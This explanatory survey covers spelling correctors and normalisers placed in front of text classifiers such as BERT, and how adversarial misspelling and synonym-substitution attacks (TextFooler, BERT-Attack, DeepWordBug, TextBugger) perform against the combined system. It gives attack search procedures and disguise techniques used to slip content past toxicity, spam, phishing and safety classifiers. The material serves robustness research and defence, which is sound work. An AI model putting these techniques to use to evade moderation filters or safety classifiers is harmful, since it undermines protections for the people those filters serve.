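# Spelling correction and other correction steps in front of black-box text classifiers, and how attacks fare against the combined system

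## Text classifiers, black-box attacks and the correction step

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate mail, or positive or negative review. Small, deliberate changes of wording can make it choose the wrong class even though a human reader would judge the text as before. Researchers call the changed text an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a second program that repairs or rewrites each text before the classifier reads it. The most familiar is a spelling corrector. An attacker who can only submit text and see the answer is then attacking both programs at once. It is still an open question how well the two programs together resist an attacker who replaces correctly spelled words with others of similar meaning.

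Most of the key experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are small by today's standards. The usual one was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which researchers train further on labelled examples of a single task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a version with 110 million parameters. BERT is still a common target, alongside newer language models. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, attacked BERT, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

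### The classifier and the step in front of it

We write f for the classifier, x for a text, f(x) for the class that f assigns to x, and y for the correct class. Our example throughout is a short review from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019): "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The review is favourable, and f correctly classifies it as positive. Swapping two letters to change "beautiful" to "beuatiful" makes f return negative. To counter such attacks, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton train a word-recognition model to recover the intended word from a misspelling. The model changes "beuatiful" back to "beautiful" before the text reaches f, which then returns positive again.

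Any procedure that repairs, normalises or rewrites the text at this point is a correction step, written t, and t(x) is the text that comes out of it. The combined system is

F(x) = f(t(x)).

The sender supplies x and receives F(x), but never sees t(x), the output of the correction step. The definition does not require t to correct spelling, or even to produce readable output. In *Robust Encodings*, for example, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) replace each word with a code that stands for a cluster of words, and train the classifier on those codes.

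Papers call a step that changes the text before it reaches the classifier either "pre-processing" or "post-processing". *Antares-Smaug* (2026) uses the term "pre-processing defences", which include a filter that removes invisible spaces and replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) uses the term "post-processing step". The names differ because the step comes before classification but after the attacker has submitted the finished text. The term "correction step" fits both points of view.

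### Misspellings and substitutions

A misspelling attack changes letters inside words. Pruthi and colleagues allow four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, inserting a letter, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They leave the first and last letters alone and skip very short words and function words, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. Classifiers lack this tolerance. A classifier that looks words up in a fixed vocabulary treats "beuatiful" as unknown, and so loses one of the most informative words in a review. A classifier that splits words into fragments, as BERT does, gets a different sequence of fragments when the word is misspelled.

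A word-substitution attack replaces words with other real words of similar meaning, such as "handsome" for "beautiful", until the label changes. A corrector that changes only misspelled words returns the new text x′ unchanged, so F(x′) = f(x′), and the attack works as well as it would on the classifier alone. An early paper, *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019), notes that spelling and grammar correction can block swapped or inserted letters but cannot handle word-level changes that cause no spelling or grammar errors.

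It is often debatable whether a substitution keeps the meaning of a text. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) shows several attacks on a review that praises a film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance". TextFooler, a well-known substitution attack, changed the phrase to "easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad". The new phrase has no spelling errors for a corrector to fix, but few readers would accept it as a paraphrase. Experiments that count such texts as successful attacks make the classifier look weaker than it is.

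### What the attacker sees

A black-box attack uses only the inputs sent to a system and the outputs it returns. A white-box attack can also read the classifier's parameters and calculate from them which change would do the most damage. A query is one text sent and the answer received. Under score-based access, the attacker sees the probability of each class, and under label-only access, only the predicted class. Suppose f gives the example review a probability of 0.98 of being positive, and one substitution lowers this to 0.90. A score-based attacker learns that the change helped, while a label-only attacker sees "positive" both times and learns very little. Many papers call the two settings soft-label and hard-label, and some call the label-only setting decision-based.

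*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, adds an intermediate level of access, in which the interface returns scores for only the few most likely classes. With two classes, this is equivalent to returning full scores, since one probability determines the other.

Papers disagree about whether a real attacker would see a classifier's confidence scores or only its labels. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue for label-only access, because somebody trying to get an abusive message past a filter learns only whether it passed. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, take the same view, arguing that most commercial interfaces give no confidence scores. Suya and colleagues, however, write that most return scores for the top classes. The realistic setting therefore probably depends on the kind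 of service, and a defence that holds only when scores are hidden rests on a narrow assumption. Queries are limited under either kind of access, because they cost money and, as Guo and colleagues note, sending many near-identical texts can give the attacker away.

### The standard search for substitutions

Two score-based attacks became standard benchmarks, TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, and BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues introduced a year later in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). Both were designed to attack a classifier f that has no correction step, and they go through the same stages.

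The search begins by ranking the words. Let p(x) be the probability that f gives to the correct class. TextFooler deletes each word w in turn and records how far the probability falls:

I(w) = p(x) − p(x without w).

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's probability to the word's score. BERT-Attack replaces the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, uses the classifier's raw score, and keeps only a set percentage of the highest-ranked words. In the example review, "triumph" and "beautiful" would presumably rank near the top and "its" near the bottom.

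Next the attack lists candidate replacements for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) tuned so that synonyms lie close together. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from BERT, which was originally trained to predict which words fit a given place in a sentence. It leaves the original word visible because, as Li and colleagues point out, if the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well.

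Many candidates would spoil the grammar or the meaning, so the attacks filter them. TextFooler drops every candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. It then uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare the sentence before and after the change, and discards candidates if the similarity is below a threshold. BERT-Attack removes function words. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms, because a model that predicts which words fit is as likely to produce "awful" as "lovely". Like TextFooler, it sets a threshold on sentence similarity.

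The attack then queries f with each surviving candidate in place. If any candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers p the most and goes on to the next word in the ranking, with the first replacement still in the text. BERT-Attack works the same way but stops at the first candidate that changes the label. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revisits a choice, and this keeps the number of queries low. For the nine-word review, TextFooler needs one query for the original, nine for the deletions and at most 50 for each of the five content words, or at most 260 in all. The total grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

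TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, breaks each attack into a goal, constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. In its catalogue, TextFooler and BERT-Attack share a search method but differ in transformation and constraints. Its documentation advises against comparing published attacks directly, since a higher success rate may come from looser constraints rather than a better search.

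Later work has changed the search more than the other parts. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, still use scores but do not rank words. Their attack picks words at random and evolves a population of altered texts with a genetic algorithm, so early choices do not restrict later ones. Label-only attacks cannot rank words by a fall in probability. Many of them replace words at random until the label changes, then work back towards the original text while keeping the label wrong. The attack of Guo and colleagues does this, and counts which positions have changed the label so far to replace the missing importance scores. Liang and colleagues start from the original text, look for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing, and replace those words.

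### Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy

The perturbation set B(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may try. For substitutions, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each position i in the text a list S(x, i) of permitted words, the original among them, and let the attacker choose freely at every position:

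B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

Such sets grow very fast with the length of the text. If each of the five content words in the example review had eight alternatives, B(x) would contain 9⁵ = 59,049 texts. For the full-length film reviews in the IMDB collection, Jia and colleagues put the median size at 10³¹.

Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the system classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and take the average over all test texts x with their correct classes y. Then, following Jones and colleagues,

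robust accuracy of F = average of ( min over x′ ∈ B(x) of 1[F(x′) = y] ).

The minimum makes this a worst-case measure: one wrong answer anywhere in B(x) and the text counts as lost. Nobody can query 10³¹ versions of a review, so most experiments report something easier. They run a particular attack a, which returns a single text a(x) from the set, and compute

accuracy under attack of F = average of 1[F(a(x)) = y].

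Because a(x) is one member of B(x), its value cannot be below the minimum over the set. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of texts for which a damaging version exists but the attack missed it. With eight alternatives per word, a greedy search over the example review would look at no more than 40 of the 59,049 altered texts. It would miss, for instance, two replacements that fool the classifier together when neither seems useful alone. The gap is guaranteed to close only if the attack tries every altered text. Pruthi and colleagues do so for single-letter edits, where the set is small. For two edits, they keep the most damaging first edit and search for a second, so their figure is again an upper limit.

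Both measures also depend on which changes B(x) allows. Chen and colleagues object that the usual sets are designed around the wrong attacker. People trying to get past a filter need their message to keep its meaning but do not care whether anyone notices the changes, so they can make changes that a set of close synonyms leaves out. High robust accuracy on such a set does not show that the classifier withstands changes outside it.

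### Fixed-example tests and re-run attacks

An experimenter can produce the attacked text for a system with a correction step in two ways. In a fixed-example test, the experimenter runs the attack against the undefended classifier f, then passes the texts it finds once through the combined system F. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced a misspelling attack called DeepWordBug, describes an early test of this kind, in which misspelled texts that the attack had already generated went through an off-the-shelf autocorrector before reaching the classifier. In a re-run attack, the search starts again from the original x, and every query passes through t, including the queries that rank the words. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for correction steps that make random changes, which they apply either "after attack"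 or "during attack", and they hold that a defence should withstand both.

The fixed-example test measures how often F(a_f(x)) = y, where a_f is the attack run against the classifier f alone. The re-run attack measures how often F(a_F(x)) = y, where a_F is the same attack run against the combined system F. Both figures are accuracies of the combined system under attack, so both are upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The fixed-example test fits an attacker who prepared a text on an unprotected copy of the classifier and gets a single try at the real system, while the re-run attack fits an attacker who can query the real system and adjust the text.

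The re-run attack will probably do more damage because its search responds to the correction step, but the definitions do not guarantee this. A greedy search guided by F can fail on a text even when F misclassifies an example made from that text against f. If an evaluation runs both tests, it can count a text as correct only when F classifies it correctly in each. This gives an upper limit on F's accuracy under attack that is at least as tight as the limit from either test alone.

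## How spelling correctors repair attacked text

The simplest corrector looks up each word of a text in a dictionary. It keeps the words it finds and replaces each of the others with the dictionary word closest in spelling, so "beuatiful" becomes "beautiful".

### Edit distance

The usual measure of similar spelling is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, and puts "beuatiful" two changes away from "beautiful". Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one change, so the two words are only one change apart. To compute it, a program fills in a table. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of the typo and the first j letters of the dictionary word, with d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other entry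 is the smallest of the following:

- d(i − 1, j) + 1, for an extra letter in the typo
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, for a missing letter
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if letter i of the typo differs from letter j of the word
- d(i − 2, j − 2) + 1, if the last two letters are the same pair in reverse order

The final entry is the distance between the whole words.

This search works best when exactly one dictionary word is close to the typo. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, took 14,742 typos from seven months of Associated Press news reports and looked for words one change away. About 47% of the typos had one candidate, 27% had none and 26% had two or more. The corrector needs a way to choose when there are several candidates, and can only leave the typo alone when there are none, as with "notcampaigning".

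A dictionary check also misses any mistake that produces another real word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, cite studies in which such mistakes made up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. One of their examples is "minuets" for "minutes".

### The noisy-channel rule

To choose between candidates, Kernighan and colleagues treated a typo as a correctly spelled word that had passed through a noisy channel, which sometimes garbles letters on their way from the typist's mind to the page. Given the typo x, the best guess is the word w with the highest probability P(w | x). By Bayes' rule,

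P(w | x) = P(w) P(x | w) / P(x).

Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the corrector can ignore it and choose the w that maximises P(w) P(x | w). The prior, P(w), measures how common the word is, and the channel model, P(x | w), measures how often somebody who means w types x. The program estimates the channel model by counting letter errors in a large collection of typos. For example, the probability of typing "acress" for "across" is the number of times people typed e for o, divided by the number of times they meant to type o.

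"Acress" is the standard worked example because six different words are one change away from it. Jurafsky and Martin take the error counts from 1990 and combine them with word frequencies from a 404-million-word collection of contemporary American English:

| Candidate w | Error | P(w) | P(x given w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | e for o | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | missing t | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 |
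| acres | extra s, in either of two places | 0.0000318 | 0.0000321 or 0.0000342 | about 1 each |
| access | r for c | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | swapped c and a | 0.00000170 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 |
| cress | extra a | 0.000000544 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 |

"Across" scores highest by a narrow margin, but the writer meant "actress", since the typo comes from a description of somebody as a "stellar and versatile acress". The original program, which took its word frequencies from 44 million words of newswire, also ranked a wrong word first. It gave "acres" 45%, "actress" 37% and "across" 18%. The correction therefore depends on the kind of text the word counts come from, and a corrector built on news reports may be a poor match for film reviews or chat messages.

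A corrector can fix this by replacing P(w) with the probability of the word in its context. In the text collection Jurafsky and Martin use, "actress" and "across" are equally likely after "versatile", at 0.000021. But the next word in the sentence, "whose", has a probability of 0.0010 after "actress" and 0.000006 after "across". Multiplying these probabilities by the channel probabilities makes "actress" about 2,000 times as likely as "across".

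The rule did fairly well even without context. Kernighan and colleagues tested their program on typos with two candidate corrections, and kept the 332 cases in which at least two of three human judges agreed on one of the candidates. The program picked the majority's choice in 87% of these cases, compared with 77% for the prior alone and 80% for the channel model alone. The judges, who could see the surrounding text, each agreed with the majority at least 97% of the time.

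The rule can also catch typos that are real words if the corrector treats every word as a possible typo. The corrector then needs a probability that the typist got the word right, which Jurafsky and Martin set at 0.95 in their example, "two of thew". ("Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength.) Keeping "thew" scores 0.95 × 9.95 × 10⁻⁸, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. Changing it to "the" scores 0.000007 × 0.48, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 35 times higher, so the corrector makes the change.

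Spelling correction does not help against a word-substitution attack. If an attacker has replaced "beautiful" with "handsome", the corrector considers only words that are a letter or so away from "handsome", which excludes "beautiful". Even if "beautiful" were a candidate, the channel model would give it almost no weight, because people almost never type "handsome" by accident when they mean "beautiful".

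### The first tests against attacks

Two papers that introduced new attacks in 2018 also tried them against a spelling corrector. One of the attacks, DeepWordBug, ranks the words of a text by their effect on the classifier's score and then misspells the highest-ranked words at random, up to a fixed total of letter changes. In the fixed-example test from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the total was 30, the corrector was a free Python package, and the classifier was a neural network that sorted news stories into four classes. Without an attack, the classifier was right 88.45% of the time. Its accuracy on the misspelled texts was as follows:

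| Change to each chosen word | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One letter substituted | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

All six changes do about the same damage to the classifier when it has no corrector, since it treats any misspelled word as unknown, but the corrector can undo some changes much better than others. Deletions are probably the hardest to repair because they remove information. In the paper's example, an insertion turns "team" into "tezam", and a deletion turns it into "tem". The only common word one change away from "tezam" is "team", but "tem" could just as well be "term", "item", "stem" or "them".

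In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested a more varied attack against a stronger corrector, Microsoft's commercial context-aware spelling checker. For each important word, the attack tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. It keeps the change that most lowers the score of the correct class. Against five detectors of toxic comments, the attack succeeded on 58% to 82% of texts without the checker and on 15% to 43% with it.

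The checker repaired fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, the lowest rate of the five changes. Human readers also had more trouble spotting substitutions than any of the misspellings. But the attack used substitutions least on these detectors, so misspellings that the checker missed probably account for many of the attacks that still worked. Li and colleagues do not say outright whether they ran the attack again with the checker in place. They refer to the success rate of generated texts "after correcting the misspelled words", which suggests a fixed-example test.

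In a test of this kind, a low accuracy is more informative than a high one, because both are only upper limits on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is at most 33.67% for any perturbation set that contains the double-deletion texts. The limit for insertions is 82.07%, but the true figure could be far lower. That result shows that the corrector can undo insertions that DeepWordBug made at random with no corrector in place. DeepWordBug never checks whether a misspelling has worked, so it was not looking for the misspellings that most damage the undefended classifier, or for ones that survive correction.

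### Correction from context

When a misspelled word is short, its spelling alone gives a corrector little evidence of which word was intended. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) count 26 dictionary words that are one letter away from "like". They describe a family of correctors, including one that Alshemali and Kalita published in 2019, that also use context. When such a corrector finds a word that isn't in its dictionary, it predicts a vector for the intended word from the surrounding words, then looks for a dictionary word that is close to the typo in spelling and to the predicted vector in meaning. It searches only when a word is unknown, so it doesn't correct an attack that substitutes one real word for another.

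*NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) trains neural networks to read a whole sentence and label each word with its correct form, without using a list of similar spellings. The labels are the 100,000 most frequent words in the training text, and if the network finds no suitable label, it keeps the original word. Because it reads the whole sentence, the network can correct "thaught" to "taught" in a question about who taught somebody calculus, and to "thought" after "I never". To make the training data, Jayanthi and colleagues misspelled about a fifth of the words in 1.6 million clean sentences, using lists of real misspellings and letter errors from a search engine's logs.

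They then compared ten correctors on nearly 70,000 genuine mistakes, mostly from essays by people learning English. GNU Aspell, a widely used free checker that ignores context, fixed 48.7% of them. JamSpell, which uses the frequencies of three-word sequences, fixed 68.9%, and the best neural network fixed 79.8%. The gap was wider on 322 sentences that each contained an ambiguous typo, such as "whitch" for "which" or "witch". Aspell fixed 18.9% of these, and a corrector based on BERT fixed 72.1%.

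A better spelling corrector does not always make a better defence. Jayanthi and colleagues used the experimental set-up of Pruthi and colleagues to compare one of their networks with the earlier word-recognition model, placing each in front of sentiment classifiers. When the attack could make two edits of any kind, replacing the earlier model with the new network raised accuracy from 52.4% to 58.0% for a classifier that reads whole words, but lowered it from 56.5% to 54.5% for one that reads both words and characters.

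A trained corrector learns to fix the kinds of errors in its training data, but attackers can use other kinds. In a separate comparison by Jayanthi and colleagues, a BERT corrector trained on random letter changes fixed 66.3% of the genuine mistakes, while one trained on realistic misspellings fixed 77.1%. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tested the word-recognition model of Pruthi and colleagues on phonetic spellings, missing vowels, missing spaces and look-alike characters, and the model did badly on nearly all of them.

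Their own corrector needs no training on misspellings. It measures the edit distance from each piece of the text to the entries in BERT's vocabulary, and turns the distances into probabilities, so that every position holds a weighted list of possible words. Since the attacker may have run words together, it repeats this for up to ten ways of dividing the text. It then hides one position at a time, and BERT predicts the hidden word from the weighted lists around it. The corrector multiplies the two results,

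P(word | typo, context) ∝ P(word | typo) × P(word | context),

and puts the new list back before moving to another position. After two rounds' worth of such steps, it takes the likeliest word at each position, and a second language model, GPT, helps to choose between the finished sentences. The method is a close relative of the noisy-channel rule, with edit distance as the channel model and BERT as the prior.

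Keller and colleagues tested the corrector without a classifier, scoring how well it restored 400 sentences. On most kinds of attack, it perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than either of its rivals, a simple spelling checker and the model of Pruthi and colleagues. Its mistakes are harder to notice than those of a word-by-word checker, however, because it gives the classifier a mostly fluent sentence with a different meaning instead of visibly garbled text. Given "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass", it produced "two large dogs rolling in the grass", although the dogs in the original were running. A heavily garbled headline about China giving American regulators access became "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". Whether such a mistake changes the class depends on the words affected. Keller and colleagues point out that restoring a sentence is harder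 than classifying it, because a classifier can sometimes reach the right answer with part of the input destroyed.

### Look-alike characters and spacing

A corrector can reverse some alterations without guessing the intended word. For example, if an attacker replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, a fixed table can map it back. This is called normalisation, and it needs no training.

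Bhalerao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, listed ten kinds of altered text that help posts begging for likes and shares escape detection. They wrote two rules to deal with five of them. The first rule joins single letters separated by spaces, then removes any symbol that appears as every other character in a word, so "l-i-k-e" becomes "like". It ignores words of fewer than three letters, because it can only detect a symbol that appears at least twice. The second rule replaces look-alike characters from a public Unicode list, along with 38 combinations of symbols that resemble a letter when written side by side.

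To test the rules, they altered every word of more than two letters in one of ten ways, chosen at random. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random engagement-bait post above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The alterations lowered the best classifier's score from 0.790 to 0.635 without the rules, and from 0.792 to 0.751 with them. The rules therefore prevented most of the damage without lowering performance on unaltered posts. A BERT classifier, which scored about 0.71 on unaltered posts, gained less from the rules, scoring 0.649 on altered posts with them and 0.612 without. The rules cover only five of the ten kinds of alteration and can't repair the others, which include swapped letters and neighbouring keys.

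In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) apply the same idea to a safety classifier for Polish text, a 124-million-parameter network that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their normaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins words whose letters have been spaced out, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers unchanged. They applied six transformations to 520 test prompts and measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed detections and false alarms and weights the five categories equally.

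The classifier scored 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The transformations lowered this to 0.405 on average, and the normaliser brought it back to 0.473. The normaliser worked best on look-alike characters, where the score returned to exactly 0.496 and every prediction matched the one for the unaltered prompt. Repeated letters lowered the score most, to 0.296, and the normaliser restored it to 0.476. It was less effective against a heavy mixture of transformations, raising the score only from 0.343 to 0.426. It made no difference when the transformation stripped the accents from Polish letters, because Górski and colleagues chose not to reverse that change. Stripping accents loses information, since it makes "sąd" (court) identical to "sad" (orchard), and the classifier performed well without them.

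Górski and colleagues call the experiment "a partly closed loop" because they wrote both the transformations and the rules that undo them, and three of the six transformations were also used in training the classifier. They conclude only that the normaliser works against the kinds of disguise they can generate, not that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Unlike TextBugger, the six transformations don't use the classifier's answers, so the test involves no search, and none of them replaces a word with another of similar meaning.

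### Delay and damage to ordinary text

A corrector has to process every text, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. The paper that introduced DeepWordBug warned in 2018 that autocorrection would add "enormous overhead", because the corrector could not handle texts in batches. The overhead depends heavily on the corrector's design. In the tests by Jayanthi and colleagues, neural correctors took between 3 and 16 milliseconds per sentence on a graphics card, and the BERT version took 7. BERT-Defense took 8 seconds per sentence on somewhat older hardware, compared with 1.34 seconds for the simple checker and 0.1 seconds for the model of Pruthi and colleagues. BERT-Defense is slow because it can make two BERT predictions per word for each of ten ways of dividing the text, or 240 predictions for a twelve-word sentence. A ten-sentence review would take about 80 seconds, which is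 too long for most live services.

Correctors also introduce errors by changing correct words. Jurafsky and Martin note that the basic noisy-channel rule tends to replace rare words, such as names, with more common ones. A dictionary that lacks valid words can also cause this problem. Kernighan and colleagues showed judges 564 words that the Unix checker had rejected, and the judges considered about 20% of them correct, including "acquirees" in a report on company takeovers.

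The figures for NeuSpell suggest that correctors can spoil many correct words. In the main test set, 6.8% of the words are misspelled, so a corrector that did nothing would leave 93.2% correct. The BERT corrector fixed 79.1% of the mistakes, yet left only 93.4% of the words correct. If both figures cover the same words, it must have spoiled about one correct word in 18. JamSpell fixed fewer mistakes but left 97.2% of the words correct, which means it spoiled fewer than one correct word in 100. Ranking correctors by how many mistakes they fix therefore ignores the words they spoil, which would affect a classifier's ordinary users.

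Correctors probably do more damage to slang and dialect than to standard prose, because dictionaries leave out many slang and dialect spellings and word counts from published text make the rest look rare. Given "winky", the program of Kernighan and colleagues favours "windy", with a probability of 69%. The NeuSpell test set consists of learners' writing, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in casual messages between native speakers. The harm would be greatest where the unusual word decides the class, as when a corrector turns a slang insult into a harmless word.

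More cautious correctors replace a word x only when the best alternative w beats it by a clear margin,

log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ,

and keep a list of items that they never change, such as numbers and single letters. Raising the threshold θ protects more names and slang, but it also lets more of an attacker's misspellings through.

Misspellings can be useful evidence for a classifier. In a collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron, about 70% of the words that the classifier did not recognise were in spam. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* warns that a corrector can remove this evidence and make a malicious message look like a normal one.

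Bhalerao and colleagues point out that people living under repressive governments may also disguise their spelling, to avoid surveillance, and that a normaliser undoes their disguise as readily as a spammer's. They urge anyone who adds a normaliser to a classifier to examine the classifier's purpose before deploying it.

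## How a corrector changes the inputs an attacker can reach

A good corrector turns many different typos into the same word. "Beuatiful", "beatiful" and "beautoful" all come out as "beautiful", so an attacker who submits all three makes the classifier read the same text three times. The attacker can still choose any text in the perturbation set B(x), but the classifier receives only the texts in

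t(B(x)) = { t(x′) : x′ ∈ B(x) }.

This is the reachable set. The robust accuracy of the combined system depends on B(x) only through this set:

robust accuracy of F = average of ( min over z ∈ t(B(x)) of 1[f(z) = y] ).

The combined system's robustness therefore depends on how many different texts remain after correction and whether f misclassifies any of them. If the corrector restores every altered version of a review to the original, and f classifies the original correctly, no attack from B(x) can succeed, however many queries the attacker makes. But an attack exists if f misclassifies even one of the remaining texts, even if the corrector repairs every other typo.

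If the corrector makes no random choices, each altered text has only one corrected version, so the reachable set cannot be larger than B(x). It can still contain texts outside B(x), because the corrector may change a typo into a word that the attacker was not allowed to write. A corrector can also produce a small reachable set and be useless. Jones and colleagues point out that a step that turned every sentence into the same output would be perfectly stable, but no classifier could then tell the sentences apart.

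The idea of protecting a classifier by merging its inputs comes from work on images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a defence that reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths its pixels, so that many slightly different images become the same one. The paper attributes the defence's success to attackers having fewer changes to choose from, and mentions spelling correction as a counterpart for text. It also acknowledges that attackers can adapt. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon demonstrated this with altered images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing.

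### Typos that become the wrong word

An ambiguous typo can add to the reachable set. Jones and colleagues give the example of "aut", which is one letter away from both "at" and "aunt". A corrector that considers each word by itself must return the same output for "aut" whichever word the writer meant. If it returns "at", an attacker can misspell "aunt" so that the classifier receives "at", and if it returns "aunt", an attacker can make the opposite change. If the corrector gives different outputs for "at" and "aunt" when they are spelled correctly, at least one of them can reach the classifier in two or more forms. Jones and colleagues designed their encodings to shrink the reachable set by giving many such words a shared code.

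Context helps a corrector restore misspelled words, but does not prevent all mistakes. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared four correctors on 2,380 toxic comments, after misspelling the most toxic word in each with one or two letter changes. When "hate" in "anti American hate groups" was misspelled as "ahte", Ekphrasis, a tool for text from social networks, changed it to "ate", and a checker based on Google's search engine left it unchanged. Overall, Ekphrasis restored 71.3% of the toxic words, a general-purpose library called PyEnchant 47.6%, and the Google checker 32.3%. The paper's own corrector, which chooses the candidate whose word vector best fits the surrounding words, restored 84.0%.

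Mistakes of this kind still limit correctors in recent systems. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tried several free correctors in front of phishing detectors. They rejected one because it relied too heavily on word frequency and made unnecessary edits, and chose another that they could limit to two letter changes. In a fixed-example test with DeepWordBug, they ran the corrector on the disguised e-mails that had fooled each detector, then classified them again. Four of the five detectors still missed more than three quarters of these e-mails, and the fifth missed 38%.

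### The semi-character network

The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues eliminates certain typos before it predicts the intended word. It builds on a network that Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. People's ability to read words with jumbled letters inspired that network.

The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. Each part uses one number per character, and the data contain 66 different characters, so a word becomes a list of 3 × 66 = 198 numbers. The network is recurrent, meaning it processes a sequence one item at a time. It reads the whole sentence in both directions and picks a word for each position from a fixed vocabulary.

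"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same list of numbers, so the network must give the same output for both, as it must for any swap of inner letters. But dropping, inserting or replacing a letter changes the counts, so the network has to learn to recover the original word. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to do this on film reviews whose words they had misspelled at random.

Pruthi and colleagues limited the network's vocabulary to 10,000 words, which left out 5.25% of the words in the test reviews. The network returns an "unknown" marker when it cannot match a word to its vocabulary. They tried three ways of handling these words. The first passes the word through as the attacker wrote it. The second replaces it with a neutral word such as "a", which is about equally common in every class. The third passes it to a background model, a second network of the same kind with a vocabulary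 of 78,470 words, trained on a larger collection of film reviews.

The background model made the corrector more accurate. When Pruthi and colleagues misspelled every word of four or more letters except function words, the corrector got 6.9% of words wrong with the background model, 10.2% with pass-through and 10.6% with the neutral word. The background model alone got 8.7% wrong, because a larger vocabulary offers more wrong words to choose from. The best free corrector they found, After the Deadline, got 11.2% wrong.

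### What happened under attack

Pruthi and colleagues ran their attack against the combined system, trying every permitted one-letter edit until the label changed. In the example review, the five content words allow 27 swaps, 32 deletions and 962 insertions (using any of 26 letters). Replacements with neighbouring keys bring the total to roughly 1,200. Because the one-edit search is exhaustive, its results are exact robust accuracies, while the two-edit results are only upper bounds.

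The table shows BERT's results on film reviews when the attacker could use all four kinds of edit. The word errors come from the earlier test of the correctors alone.

| Defence | Word errors | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on random typos | – | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Further training on successful attacks | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
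| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network, background model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
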